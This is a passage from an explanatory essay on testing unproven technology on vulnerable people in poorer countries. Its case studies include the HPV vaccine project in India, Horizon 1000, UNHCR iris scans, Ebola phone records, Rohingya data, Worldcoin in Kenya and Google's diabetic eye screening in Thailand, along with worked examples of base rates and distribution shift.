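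The other two conditions are less certain. Selling a similar product later does not show that the refugees' conversations improved it. Coppi writes that Karim never got beyond a prototype and followed fixed rules, which would limit both what X2AI could learn and how many refugees it could harm. Paudel's list of the seven groups Madianou interviewed does not include refugees. The charge is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests.

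Some experts Coppi consulted said the aid sector has recorded no concrete harm from AI. Others replied that nobody systematically looks for it. Both may be right. Most of the systems Coppi mapped are still experiments or pilots open only to selected users, which would also keep recorded harm low.

### Research, quality improvement or ordinary service

"Pilot" is not a legal category, so a ministry that puts an AI adviser into 40 clinics for six months can call the project a pilot whether it is running a study, trying to improve the clinics or offering a new service. The rules that apply depend on which of these it is doing.

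US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge, meaning knowledge that is useful beyond the place that produced it. Quality improvement aims to make care better in the places taking part. Ordinary service aims only to help whoever comes through the door. Practice varies between countries and institutions, but the usual differences are these:

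| | Research | Quality improvement | Ordinary service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by an ethics committee | Normally required in advance | Often a brief check or an exemption | None |
| Consent | To joining the study, unless a committee waives it | Usually only to the care itself | Only to the care itself |
| Publication of results | Expected | Optional | Rare |
| Access after the project ends | Planned in advance for clinical trials | Up to the clinic and funder | Up to the provider |

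The lighter categories exist for good reasons. A clinic that reorganises its queue to shorten waiting times should not need signed consent from every patient. But the categories fit less well when nobody yet knows whether a new tool helps or harms. The boundary with research is also hard to place, and organisers usually make the first judgement about where their project falls. Researchers studied AI Consult, an assistant for clinicians in Nairobi, as quality improvement. A developer that uses lessons from 40 clinics in its product worldwide has gained knowledge that is useful elsewhere, yet it may argue that the project is not research because it never meant to publish.

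Three international codes set out protections that people may lose when a project is called a "pilot". The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, permits medical research with particularly vulnerable people only if it responds to their health needs and they stand to benefit from the results. Participants must give free and informed consent. An ethics committee must approve the plan beforehand, and international projects need approval in both the sponsor's country and the host country. Sponsors and researchers must ensure compensation for people injured by the research. Before a trial starts, they must also arrange for participants who still need a successful treatment to keep receiving it afterwards, unless an ethics committee approves an exception.

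The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) extend the duty to provide access from the participants to the whole community when research takes place in a low-resource setting. Researchers and sponsors must make every effort, together with the government, to make any resulting product available to that community as soon as possible. They must also consult the community when planning the study. A research ethics committee may waive individual consent if the study would otherwise be impracticable, has important social value and carries no more than minimal risk.

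The TRUST Code, which an EU-funded project published in 2018 to combat ethics dumping, covers every discipline, including computer science. It requires researchers to decide with local partners whether a study is relevant, and to adapt consent to local conditions so that people understand what they are agreeing to. It also directly addresses the first condition of arbitrage by ruling out research in a poorer country that a richer one would severely restrict or prohibit, unless local conditions justify an exception and the researchers explain it.

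These duties generally apply only if the organisers call the project research. Otherwise, nobody has to ask an independent committee whether the project meets a local need. Patients may never learn that software helped produce their advice, and the funder can end the service without a plan for those who relied on it. Laws on medical negligence, data protection and medical devices still apply, so patients keep some protection if the country enforces them.

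### The HPV vaccine project in India

The same argument has already taken place in India over a medical product. In 2009 PATH, an American health nonprofit, began giving girls aged 10 to 14 the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. The Gates Foundation paid for the project, and the manufacturers, Merck and GlaxoSmithKline, donated the vaccines. PATH worked with the Indian Council of Medical Research and the governments of Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat, and the project reached more than 20,000 girls. PATH called it a "demonstration project" because it was meant to find out how best to deliver the vaccine and so help India decide whether to adopt it.

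The government suspended the project in April 2010 after activists publicised the deaths of seven girls who had received the vaccine. An official inquiry found that the vaccine was very unlikely to have caused their deaths. One girl had drowned, for example, and another had died from a snakebite. But the inquiry also found serious faults in how the project had obtained consent.

In August 2013 a committee of India's parliament went much further, holding that the project was in substance a clinical trial and that calling it a demonstration had allowed PATH to avoid the rules for trials. The committee described 9,543 consent forms from Andhra Pradesh, 2,763 of which school hostel wardens had signed in place of the girls' parents. The committee also criticised the lack of insurance and the weak arrangements for detecting and treating side effects. It accused PATH of serving the manufacturers'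 commercial interests, since adoption by the national vaccination programme would have guaranteed them large sales.

PATH rejected these findings, replying that India had licensed both vaccines before the project began, after trials of their safety and effectiveness, so the project was not testing the vaccines. It also said that Indian authorities and ethics committees had approved the project, and that the state government had authorised the wardens to sign. PATH's first point is strong, because studying how to deliver an approved vaccine is different from studying whether it works, and the vaccine does prevent cancer. India did not add it to the national programme for more than a decade, and supporters of vaccination blame the controversy for part of that delay.

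The defence does not address the complaint about consent. Parents are entitled to decide about a vaccination even if it isn't called a trial, and getting the state's permission did not inform them. Two state governments and a national research council were involved and the problem still occurred, so having official partners does not prove that anyone has protected the participants.

PATH's best argument was that it could point to earlier trials and a licence. The sponsor of an LLM-based health adviser often has neither for the version and setting it plans to use, so "we are only testing delivery" is a weaker defence for AI projects. However, a clinic can switch off software the same day and a nurse can ignore its advice, whereas an injection can't be withdrawn once given.

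### Horizon 1000

The largest current test of these questions may be Horizon 1000. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes it as a "pilot initiative". *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Gates named Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries.

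A thousand clinics is a lot for a pilot. If each saw 30 patients a day, a modest figure made up for illustration, the tools could affect 30,000 consultations daily. The funding comes to only $50,000 per clinic over about three years, and part of that is technology and technical support, not cash.

The project also covers tasks with very different risks. OpenAI mentions reducing paperwork and helping health workers follow complex guidelines. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million 'Horizon 1000' initiative*, reports that Gates also wants the tools to reach people's homes and told an audience in Davos that Africans should have a free AI "health advisor". A nurse can correct a mistake in the summary of a visit, but there may be no one to catch a mistake in advice given to a parent at home.

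In the announcement's one sentence on evaluation, OpenAI promises to learn openly and to measure success "by what meaningfully improves care for patients" and health workers. That is a reasonable aim, but it does not specify a study design, comparison group, measure of harm or stopping rule. The announcement also does not classify the work as research, quality improvement or service, or specify who will own the data and who will compensate an injured patient. The partners may have settled these matters in agreements with Rwanda. Utah, by contrast, published its contract with Nolla, so outsiders could check its terms.

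Rwanda has its own reasons for taking part. Paula Ingabire, its technology minister, said in Davos that the country wants tools to support its more than 60,000 community health workers, who see malaria in about 70% of their cases. It also hopes to predict outbreaks and avoid running out of medicines. She insisted that models must be trained on Rwandan data and address real local problems, and said that Rwanda was also talking to Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Because Rwanda knows what it needs and has a second possible supplier, it is less helpless than some critics imagine.

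Rwanda is short of health workers, but the size of the shortage is unclear. Gates says the country has one health worker per 1,000 people, against a recommended four, and would need 180 years to close the gap at the current pace. According to Cullinan, Ingabire said Rwanda had set out two years earlier to quadruple its health workforce in four years and had almost done so. If both were counting the same workers, they cannot both be right. The difference matters because the case for accepting an unproven tool is stronger when patients would otherwise have no health worker to see.

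Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, expects AI to spread faster in poorer countries partly because, in Cullinan's paraphrase, richer ones are more regulated. That resembles the incentive behind arbitrage. But in his own words, Sands gave a different reason, that AI there would fill jobs that nobody holds and so meet less resistance from staff. He also warned that many African clinics lack internet and some lack electricity, and that developers often have a tool before they have a problem for it to solve.

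Other criticism concerns money. *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) calls Rwanda the "initial testing ground" and notes that earlier technology projects struggled once their first funding ran out. Semafor, which published the article, discloses that the Gates Foundation funds one of its series. *The Gates Foundation Brings OpenAI Into African Health Systems*, from the Kenyan technology site TechTrendsKE, links the program's timing to the aid cuts, which left smaller budgets that increasingly have to be justified by efficiency. A health ministry that has just lost foreign money may find it hard to refuse free technology, even if it would have preferred nurses.

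Rwanda also offers an example of a more cautious order of testing. PATH, which ran the HPV project, describes the research in *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*. An LLM reads a consultation transcript and suggests a diagnosis, a treatment plan and whether to refer the patient. The health worker never sees the suggestions, so they cannot affect the patient's care, and a panel of experts judges them. A study like this can find dangerous errors before anyone acts on them, but only a later trial with real decisions can show whether health workers would use the advice well.

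As of July 2026, public accounts still described Horizon 1000 mostly as a plan. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), a New Times article from Kigali, describes the goal of 1,000 clinics and the Rwandan pilot but gives no results or number of clinics reached. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) carried a speech Gates gave in Rwanda that month, in which he argued that AI should come to Africa early in its development because waiting until rich countries had benefited would widen the gap in health. That is a serious argument for including Africans early, but it does not address how many clinics should go first or what should make them stop.

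Without the terms on data, liability and supervision, nobody outside the project can say whether Horizon 1000 meets the three conditions of arbitrage.

Funding is growing quickly. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years (allAfrica, *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI*, 2026). Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, expects the figure to rise, but he told Bishop (*Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, 2026) that AI cannot make up for the billions governments have cut from global health. Reserving 5% of the new money for local evaluation would provide $50 million, as much as the whole of Horizon 1000.

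## Earlier pilots with iris scans, refugee records and phone data

Horizon 1000 is too recent to have results, but some projects have a longer record. Since 2002, aid agencies, university researchers and a cryptocurrency company have tried out or promoted new ways of identifying and tracking people. Their subjects were Afghan refugees going home, West Africans during an Ebola epidemic, Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and Kenyans who wanted free tokens. Little of this was AI in the current sense, but enough time has passed for outsiders to ask where the data went and who suffered from mistakes.

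Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald (2017) argue in *Do no harm* that aid work in a war zone is always uncertain, but that proven methods do not become experimental just because the place is dangerous. They are concerned with agencies that take untested methods into unstable places, usually calling this innovation. They describe three kinds of harm that such experiments can cause. An experiment can expose people who depend on aid to risks that others avoid, which they call the distribution of harm. It can also use up scarce money and attention, and it can leave the agency with legal liability and a damaged reputation.

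A technology can cause harm both when it fails and when it works. An iris scanner may mistake one refugee for another, but even a scanner that identifies every refugee correctly puts them in danger if the government they fled obtains the records.

### Iris scans of returning Afghans, from 2002

After the Taliban lost power in 2001, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, helped Afghans in Pakistan to go home. Each received $5 to $30 for transport, household goods and wheat flour. Some people claimed this package more than once. By October 2002 the agency had used methods such as interviews and family photographs to turn away more than 396,000 false claimants, according to UNHCR's *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology* (2002). It had just begun testing iris recognition at a centre near Peshawar.

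A camera photographed the refugee's iris, and software turned the pattern into a code and compared it with every code already stored. If one matched, UNHCR concluded that the person had already received the package and refused a second one. The agency promised accuracy, and one staff member, who had found it hard to recognize faces from memory, said that "the machine can't make a mistake". The agency also promised privacy, because it stored the codes without names.

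Airports and high-security compounds had used iris scanning for years, according to AP's *U.N. Afghan Aid Program Relies on Iris Scanning*. University of Cambridge's *Introduction to Iris Recognition*, a page on the algorithms UNHCR used, dates their first large deployment to 2001, at the borders of the United Arab Emirates. But UNHCR believed that nobody had used the technology in the field before, in heat and dust, and here the agency used it to decide who received aid.

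The trial registered about 15,000 people, far fewer than the 120,000 UNHCR had hoped for, and the agency rejected about 200. A year later, UNHCR's *Afghanistan* (2003) reported 202,000 checks and about 1,000 refusals, and said the system had performed "flawlessly". By then the agency had lowered the minimum age for scans to six because it suspected adults of taking the same children through repeatedly. Statewatch, a European civil-liberties group, objected in its own *Afghanistan* that the scans were compulsory even for small children, and asked for guarantees that no third party would see the data.

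The scans probably did not pay for themselves by catching cheats. At the trial's cost of $2 a person, 202,000 checks come to about $400,000, while refusing 1,000 people saved at most $30,000 in cash, plus the food and household goods. The scans may also have deterred many people from trying, but there is no way to count them.

The privacy measure caused a more serious problem. Jacobsen and Steinacker (2021) explain in *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age* that the stored images had no names attached, so a refugee whom the software wrongly matched to one could not prove that it showed someone else's iris. UNHCR's staff could not overrule the match. According to the paper, the flaw came to light only fifteen years after the system began. Steinacker once ran registration and biometrics at UNHCR, so this is partly an insider's account.

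Nobody knows how many people UNHCR wrongly refused, but the expected number rises much faster than the number of refugees. Because the software compares each newcomer with everyone already stored, a database of N people requires about N²/2 comparisons:

**Expected false matches ≈ (N² ÷ 2) × error rate per comparison**

Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10 billion comparisons. The 15,000 people in the trial would then produce about 0.01 false matches, and the 202,000 people checked in the first year would produce two. The database eventually held more than four million images, which would produce about 800. The Cambridge page describes the algorithms as reliable enough for national-sized databases, and if the error rate were a hundred times lower, the total would be eight. At either rate, a trial with no false matches was likely,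 and UNHCR could learn little from it about how a database twenty times the size of the first year's would perform.

It is not entirely clear where the data went. Jacobsen and Steinacker describe a stand-alone UNHCR database, but Jacobsen had written in *Making design safe for citizens* (2010) that the project linked refugee databases to international ones. Jacobsen reports in *Political Violence and Humanitarian Technology* that companies bidding for a new system asked in 2013 whether UNHCR would exchange biometric data with partners, and the agency answered that this was "not relevant". UNHCR's newer system links each image to a person, so staff can check a disputed match. People the old system wrongly refused have little hope of compensation, because its database cannot show who they were.

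### Phone records during the Ebola epidemic, 2014–2015

The West African Ebola epidemic infected 28,616 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and killed 11,310 of them. In 2014 researchers and aid organisations pressed for access to call detail records, which show who phoned whom, when, and through which mast. *Containing the Ebola Outbreak* (Wesolowski et al., 2014) called the benefits "clear", because travel was spreading the virus and the records could show how people travelled. Brookings' *How to use big data to combat Ebola* added that African countries had little other data, but they did have 89 mobile phones for every 100 inhabitants.

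The main precedent for using phone data against Ebola was a 2012 malaria study, in which Harvard epidemiologists used records from nearly 15 million Kenyan phones to show that people travelling for work carried the parasite to new areas. Erikson (2018), an anthropologist who was in Sierra Leone early in the Ebola outbreak, argues in *Cell Phones ≠ Self and Other Problems with Big Data Detection* that this method did not suit Ebola. Mosquitoes spread malaria, so it helps to know roughly where large numbers of people go. Ebola spreads through body fluids, and in this epidemic it spread mainly when people nursed the sick or prepared the dead for burial. Health workers therefore had to find particular patients and the people who had touched them, which they could not do with phone mast data.

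Phones also didn't correspond reliably to individual people. One 17-year-old in Freetown told Erikson he had owned six phones in five years, an HIV counsellor used four at once, and in rural areas a village might share one. Coverage was patchy in the border region where the outbreak began.

Some of this criticism is misplaced. Wesolowski and colleagues argued that uneven phone ownership has little effect on estimates of general travel patterns. Phone sharing also matters less for these estimates than for tracing one patient. But according to Sandvik and colleagues, humanitarians also justified their requests as a way to speed up contact tracing, and nobody had a tested method for doing that with phone data.

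Accounts differ on whether anyone got the records. In October 2014 The Economist's *Ebola and big data call for help* described them as a promising but unused tool. Erikson writes that talks in Sierra Leone broke down and the researchers received nothing. Sandvik and colleagues say that humanitarians did get access "in some places", probably illegally, but do not name the places. McDonald, one of the three, makes the legal argument in *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster*, which examines privacy and property law in Liberia. Erikson and Sandvik's group could both be right about different countries, but the accusation of illegality would be stronger if Sandvik's group had named a phone company and a recipient.

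Sandvik and colleagues considered the diversion of scarce resources to a method that did not work a worse harm than the loss of privacy. Erikson credits the end of the epidemic in Sierra Leone largely to face-to-face contact tracing, in which hundreds of Sierra Leoneans went from house to house, and says phone records contributed nothing. None of these authors estimates how much money or staff time the phone data took from that work. If the phone data mainly took up the time of epidemiologists in Boston, the loss may have been small. Sandvik and colleagues warn of legal liability but describe no organisation that was held accountable.

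### Rohingya records that reached Myanmar, 2017–2021

More than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh after the army attacked their villages in August 2017. Bangladesh and UNHCR registered them, recorded their biometric data and gave them cards that they used to get aid. *Unfinished Critique and the Duality of Humanitarian Digital Technologies* (Fast, 2026) reviews a book by Mirca Madianou. According to Madianou, refugees protested because the registration classed them as "Myanmar nationals", which they saw as erasing the Rohingya as a people. They also feared that their data would reach the government they had fled.

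In June 2021, Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar the names of at least 830,000 refugees, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could assess who might return. Fast's summary has UNHCR sharing the data, but according to Human Rights Watch, UNHCR helped collect it and Bangladesh passed it on. Nearly all of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said that staff had told them to register for aid and had not mentioned Myanmar. One later noticed that somebody had ticked a box on his English-language receipt agreeing to the data sharing.

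UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said that staff had asked refugees whether they agreed to the sharing and had explained that they would get the card either way. UNHCR also had a reason to want the data shared, because Myanmar denies most Rohingya citizenship and a refugee who wants to go home needs Myanmar's government to accept that they lived there. The twenty-four interviews suggest that the explanation failed to reach some refugees, but they are too few to establish what staff told hundreds of thousands of people. When Bangladesh prepared the first returns in November 2018, many refugees on the approved lists went into hiding, and nobody agreed to go.

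### Worldcoin in Kenya, 2021–2025

Worldcoin was a commercial project, not an aid project. According to Techpoint Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' biometric data following court order*, its backers first presented it in Africa as a tool for financial inclusion. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded Worldcoin, and Tools for Humanity, a US company with a German subsidiary, runs it. Its Orb device scans people's irises to confirm that they are human and have not signed up before. In return, they receive a digital identity and some cryptocurrency.

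Much of Worldcoin's early recruitment took place in poorer countries. In 2022 MIT Technology Review interviewed people in six countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and Sudan but also Norway, and reported deceptive marketing, more data collection than the company had acknowledged, and a failure to obtain informed consent. Worldcoin had by then signed up about half a million people. The company described this as a field test and said it was temporarily keeping extra data to train its algorithms and would delete the scans once training was complete.

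Worldcoin began collecting data in Kenya in May 2021, according to *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The law firm Michalsons gives the year as 2022. Worldcoin launched publicly in Kenya in mid-2023, giving each person scanned tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly $50. Crowds queued at a Nairobi conference centre. More than 350,000 Kenyans registered, about a quarter of Worldcoin's users worldwide, before the government suspended the project in August.

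The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional-law group, and other organisations took the company to court. On 5 May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court ruled that the data collection had been unlawful. Kenyan law requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of privacy risks, before high-risk processing begins, and Worldcoin had not carried out an adequate one. The judge held that the tokens had induced people to consent, and that users could not withdraw consent without losing the tokens. Worldcoin had also bundled several uses of the data into one agreement, and local agents had accepted the terms on users' behalf. The company had sent the scans abroad without proof of adequate safeguards.

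The company's lawyers argued that campaign groups had no standing to sue, and that judicial review, a procedure normally used against public bodies, did not apply to private firms. Nation's *Worldcoin* reports that the judge rejected both arguments. Outside court, the company has said that it complies with local law and that by default the Orb deletes its images after converting them to a code. The project's basic purpose is also defensible. As AI makes convincing fake accounts easier to create, a way to prove that an account belongs to one real person could be useful, and it would be unfair to offer it only in rich countries.

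The court banned the company from collecting more data unless it met the legal requirements, and ordered it to delete the Kenyan data within seven days under the Data Protection Commissioner's supervision. By November 2025 the commissioner's officials had travelled to Germany to watch the company destroy the scans, although a parliamentary committee had earlier reported that the data was on Amazon's servers in South Africa. The scans may have been in both places, but the discrepancy suggests that even the Kenyan state found them hard to trace.

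If iris scans from Kenya improved Worldcoin's algorithms, the company keeps those improvements even after deleting the scans.

### Which cases come close to arbitrage

| Case | Weaker safeguards than at home | Learning flows back to the developer | Local people bear the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan iris scans | Met | Argued, not shown | Met, though nobody knows how many people |
| Ebola phone records | Not shown | Not shown | Possible, but nobody measured it |
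| Rohingya records | Probably met | Not shown | Met |
| Worldcoin in Kenya | Met in enforcement, less clearly in law | Likely | Mostly met |

British airports used the same iris algorithms with better safeguards. More than a million frequent travellers enrolled in a scheme that let them cross the border without showing a passport. A match opened the gate, and anyone the camera did not recognise could presumably still show a passport. At the Pakistani centres, refugees were refused if the system found a match, and they had no document that could disprove the match.

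Kenya had stronger safeguards on paper than the United States. Its 2019 data protection law required an impact assessment, while the United States has no general federal privacy law. But Techpoint Africa reports that Worldcoin kept collecting data after Kenya's regulator told it to stop, until the government suspended it. At its 2023 launch, Worldcoin did not offer its tokens to people in the United States, where the rules on cryptocurrency were unsettled. These facts are consistent with arbitrage, but they don't show that the company chose Kenya for its weak enforcement.

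There is less evidence that developers applied lessons from these projects in their home countries. IT World Canada identifies BioID Technologies, a Swiss company, as the developer of UNHCR's iris application. Jacobsen argued in 2010 that the refugees had in effect helped to make the technology safe for citizens elsewhere. The later article with Sandvik and McDonald makes this claim conditional on improved technology having gone back to richer countries. Airports were already using iris recognition, so they did not need the Afghan project to show that it worked. Worldcoin is a stronger case because the company said it used field-test data to train its algorithms.

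The founder of Zipline, a drone company, gave the clearest statement of such a plan in 2016, when the company was about to start flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda. In a remark quoted by Sandvik and colleagues, the founder said that proving medical deliveries safe would "rapidly increase the adoption of this kind of technology in the US". Patients in Rwanda could benefit from the deliveries while Zipline gathered evidence for American regulators, so a project is not exploitative just because a company uses what it learns back home.

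The taxonomy also shows that the cases differ in how harm could arise. The Afghan database could harm people by matching the wrong person, whereas the Rohingya records endangered people because they worked. That danger did not depend on anyone testing an immature product, and UNHCR had already used biometrics at more than 125 sites by 2013. The main criticism of the work with Ebola phone records is that it wasted effort.

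Worldcoin is the only one of the four that ended in a court order. Sandvik and colleagues point out that the UN has legal immunity, which companies working with it can exploit to test new ideas. Kenyan groups won a case against Tools for Humanity, but an Afghan refugee could not easily have brought a similar case against UNHCR. Calling a project humanitarian can therefore leave people with fewer remedies than they would have against a business.

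### Consent from people who need the aid or the money

In 2003 Samina, an 18-year-old Afghan queuing at the iris-scanning centre, told an AP reporter that showing her face to strangers was against her culture, "but we have to go home and this is the only way". UNHCR had hired women to operate the cameras for female refugees, which may have made the scan easier to bear, but she still did not have the option to refuse it.

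Science for the People's *IrisGuard, the World Food Programme, and the UN Refugee Agency* quotes a World Food Programme warning that refusing to provide required information may make assistance impossible. In 2019 the agency partly suspended food aid in Yemen after the Houthi authorities opposed biometric registration. The agency had reason to worry about food theft, but hungry people had no say in its dispute with the Houthis.

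Paying people for their data is different from requiring it for aid. A Kenyan who declined the Orb's scan was no worse off than before, while an Afghan who refused a scan lost help meant for every returning refugee. One could also reasonably object that the Kenyan ruling was paternalistic, since adults accept unpleasant or risky work for money, researchers often pay volunteers, and $50 may matter more to a poor family than a code derived from someone's iris.

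The objection holds only if people know what they are selling. Kenyans whose agents accepted the terms for them did not know, and paying them less would not have fixed that. Payment is also harder to defend when people must give it back to withdraw. A company could delete their scans and let them keep the tokens, although some people would then sign up just for the money.

The practical remedy in aid programs is to give people who refuse the scan or dispute a match another way to qualify. UNHCR already had interviews and photographs, and aid groups elsewhere had marked recipients with invisible ink or given them wristbands. These methods were slower and easier to cheat, but keeping one as an alternative would have made consent more meaningful and given wrongly matched refugees another chance.

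### What carries over to AI that decides or advises

Of the four, the Afghan iris system is the closest to an AI system that makes decisions. It gave each person a score, compared the score with a threshold and refused aid based on the result. A program that uses phone data or satellite images to choose which households get cash works similarly. It too needs records that let people contest mistakes, and staff with the authority to overrule its decisions.

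None of the four cases tested a system that gives advice. A health chatbot's answers are harder to grade than an iris match, and the patient may or may not act on them. The iris scans are therefore almost no evidence of how often a medical LLM will cause harm, or whether a nurse will catch its mistakes. The Ebola case is slightly more comparable, because researchers wanted to apply a method from one disease and country to another without first checking that it fitted.

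The cases also cannot show how often such projects go wrong, because critics chose them for their failures. Fast makes this complaint about three recent books on humanitarian technology, including Madianou's, which she finds convincing but too reliant on examples of failure. A list of registration schemes that fed people and leaked no data would be just as unrepresentative.

The lessons about data apply to AI advisers more directly. A health chatbot collects questions about pregnancy, HIV or violence at home, often linked to a phone number that identifies the person asking. Even if every answer is correct, these records could reach a hostile government, as the Rohingya data did, or a company could use them to train its next model, as Worldcoin did with its field-test scans.

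## Why a system that works elsewhere can fail locally

An AI system can also harm people by being wrong, even if it was accurate where its developers built it. A common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. For example, a program trained to recognise disease in sharp photographs from a well-equipped hospital may make errors in a clinic with a cheaper camera and daylight coming through the window. It may mistake a shadow for a sign of disease, or miss a real sign inside the shadow.

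In statistical notation, x is the input, such as a photograph of an eye, and y is the fact to be predicted, such as whether the patient has a disease. The disease rate, P(y), can differ between two places. The way a diseased eye looks in a photograph, P(x | y), can also differ, because cameras, lighting and patients' other illnesses vary. For a system that gives advice, the right answer to the same question, P(y | x), can change too, since national guidelines may recommend different drugs for the same symptoms. Simple arithmetic can correct for a known difference in disease rates, but finding out whether a system can read local images or give sound local advice requires testing it there.

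A system can also fail when local data resemble the data it was trained on. It may read every image correctly and still not help patients because the internet is down or the nearest eye surgeon is a day's travel away.

### What a positive result means

Two numbers usually describe how accurate a predictor is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. Even if both stay the same from one country to the next, a positive result can become much less trustworthy, because it also depends on how common the disease is:

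**Chance that a positive result is right = (sensitivity × disease rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × disease rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − disease rate)]**

The part before the division sign is the share of all people whom the system flags correctly. The part after it adds the people whom the system flags wrongly. Suppose that a system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Where 10% of people have the disease, the sum is:

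(0.90 × 0.10) ÷ [(0.90 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.90)] = 0.09 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 67%

Where 1% have it:

(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ [(0.90 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.99)] = 0.009 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 15%

The reason is easier to see in whole people. If the clinic screens 10,000 of them, the results are:

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Sick people missed | 100 | 10 |
| Healthy people flagged | 450 | 495 |
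| Healthy people cleared | 8,550 | 9,405 |
| Positive results that are right | 67% | 15% |

Where the disease is rare, the number of real cases falls by nine-tenths but the number of false alarms hardly changes, so five or six healthy people travel to hospital for every sick one. But a negative result is more reassuring, since it is wrong about once in 940 times instead of once in 87.

A system that works in one place can fail elsewhere in the same country. A tuberculosis detection program that works well in a chest hospital, where many patients have the disease, will raise far more false alarms per real case if health workers use it door to door. Rich countries have this problem too. In a six-month trial at a general practice in Perth, Australia, software for detecting eye disease produced many false positives among 193 patients. The limbic, a medical news site, reports that the evaluators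 blamed poor images and the low rate of disease in the community.

Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the patients. If people in one district visit a nurse early, their disease will be milder and harder to see in a photograph, and sensitivity may fall. A developer who uses sensitivity and specificity figures from another country is assuming that patients in both places are equally ill.

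### Google's eye screening in Thailand

The best-known case of medical AI being used under local conditions is Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take up to ten weeks. Google's system had detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy in laboratory tests and could in principle produce a result within ten minutes.

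Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used the system in 11 Thai clinics. Over eight months the researchers visited the clinics regularly, watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses. The patients had agreed to take part, and doctors supervised their care.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and, as a sensible precaution against wrong answers, set it to reject any image below a certain standard. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong. Some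 nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted.

The system also needed the internet, because it sent each image to Google's servers for analysis. It was meant to shorten a ten-week wait, but slow connections at several clinics lengthened the morning queue. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients".

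During the study, the researchers had eye specialists begin reviewing rejected images together with the patient's records. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that a blurred photograph then no longer led automatically to a referral. The system also helped the nurses, who could identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner.

Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the developers should have done much of this fieldwork before the system reached patients, because nurses could have warned them about the lighting and the workload. This seems right about the images, since Google could have run a few hundred ordinary clinic photographs through the software beforehand and counted the rejections without affecting any patient. It is less clear that interviews would have predicted how nurses and patients would react to a rejection.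 Okolo also credits the study as the first known of its kind, and a developer that publishes its own system's faults helps others avoid them.

The Thai study is a doubtful case of innovation arbitrage. The system had a European safety mark that also covered Thailand, but the US regulator had not yet approved it, so Google was trying it on Thai patients before it could sell it at home. Google learned from the study, while patients had to make extra journeys and miss work. However, the patients had consented, the Thai health ministry was a partner and doctors supervised the work. One would expect the same protections in an American trial, so it is hard to show that the study met the first condition, weaker safeguards than at home.

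### Later results from Thailand and India

Google had run the fieldwork alongside a larger clinical study, whose results came out two years later. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. A retina specialist also read every image as a safety check, and a separate panel of specialists settled the correct diagnosis. The AI identified 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease (its sensitivity), compared with 84.8% for the specialists doing the safety check. Specificity was about 95% for both.

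This is good evidence that the software could read images of Thai patients' eyes. The earlier findings still stand, because they concerned convenience rather than accuracy. The programme referred nearly a third of the patients, including people with unreadable images or poor eyesight as well as those with the disease. Google and a Bangkok hospital paid for the study.

The same system has a longer record in India, where Aravind, a chain of eye hospitals in Tamil Nadu, has used it to screen more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample from 45 sites, with three American ophthalmologists grading each image. For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system rated four severe cases as moderate, but it also referred moderate cases to a doctor, so every patient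 in the sample with severe disease got a referral.

A positive result is also less reliable where the disease is rarer. In the Indian data, 3.7% of patients had severe disease, and the system was right 50.7% of the time when it reported it. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that would fall to about 21% in a population where 1% had severe disease. For Aravind, finding the severe cases was probably worth the false alarms. Brant and colleagues estimate that the system has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease since 2019, and they note that half of untreated eyes at the most advanced stage go blind within five years.

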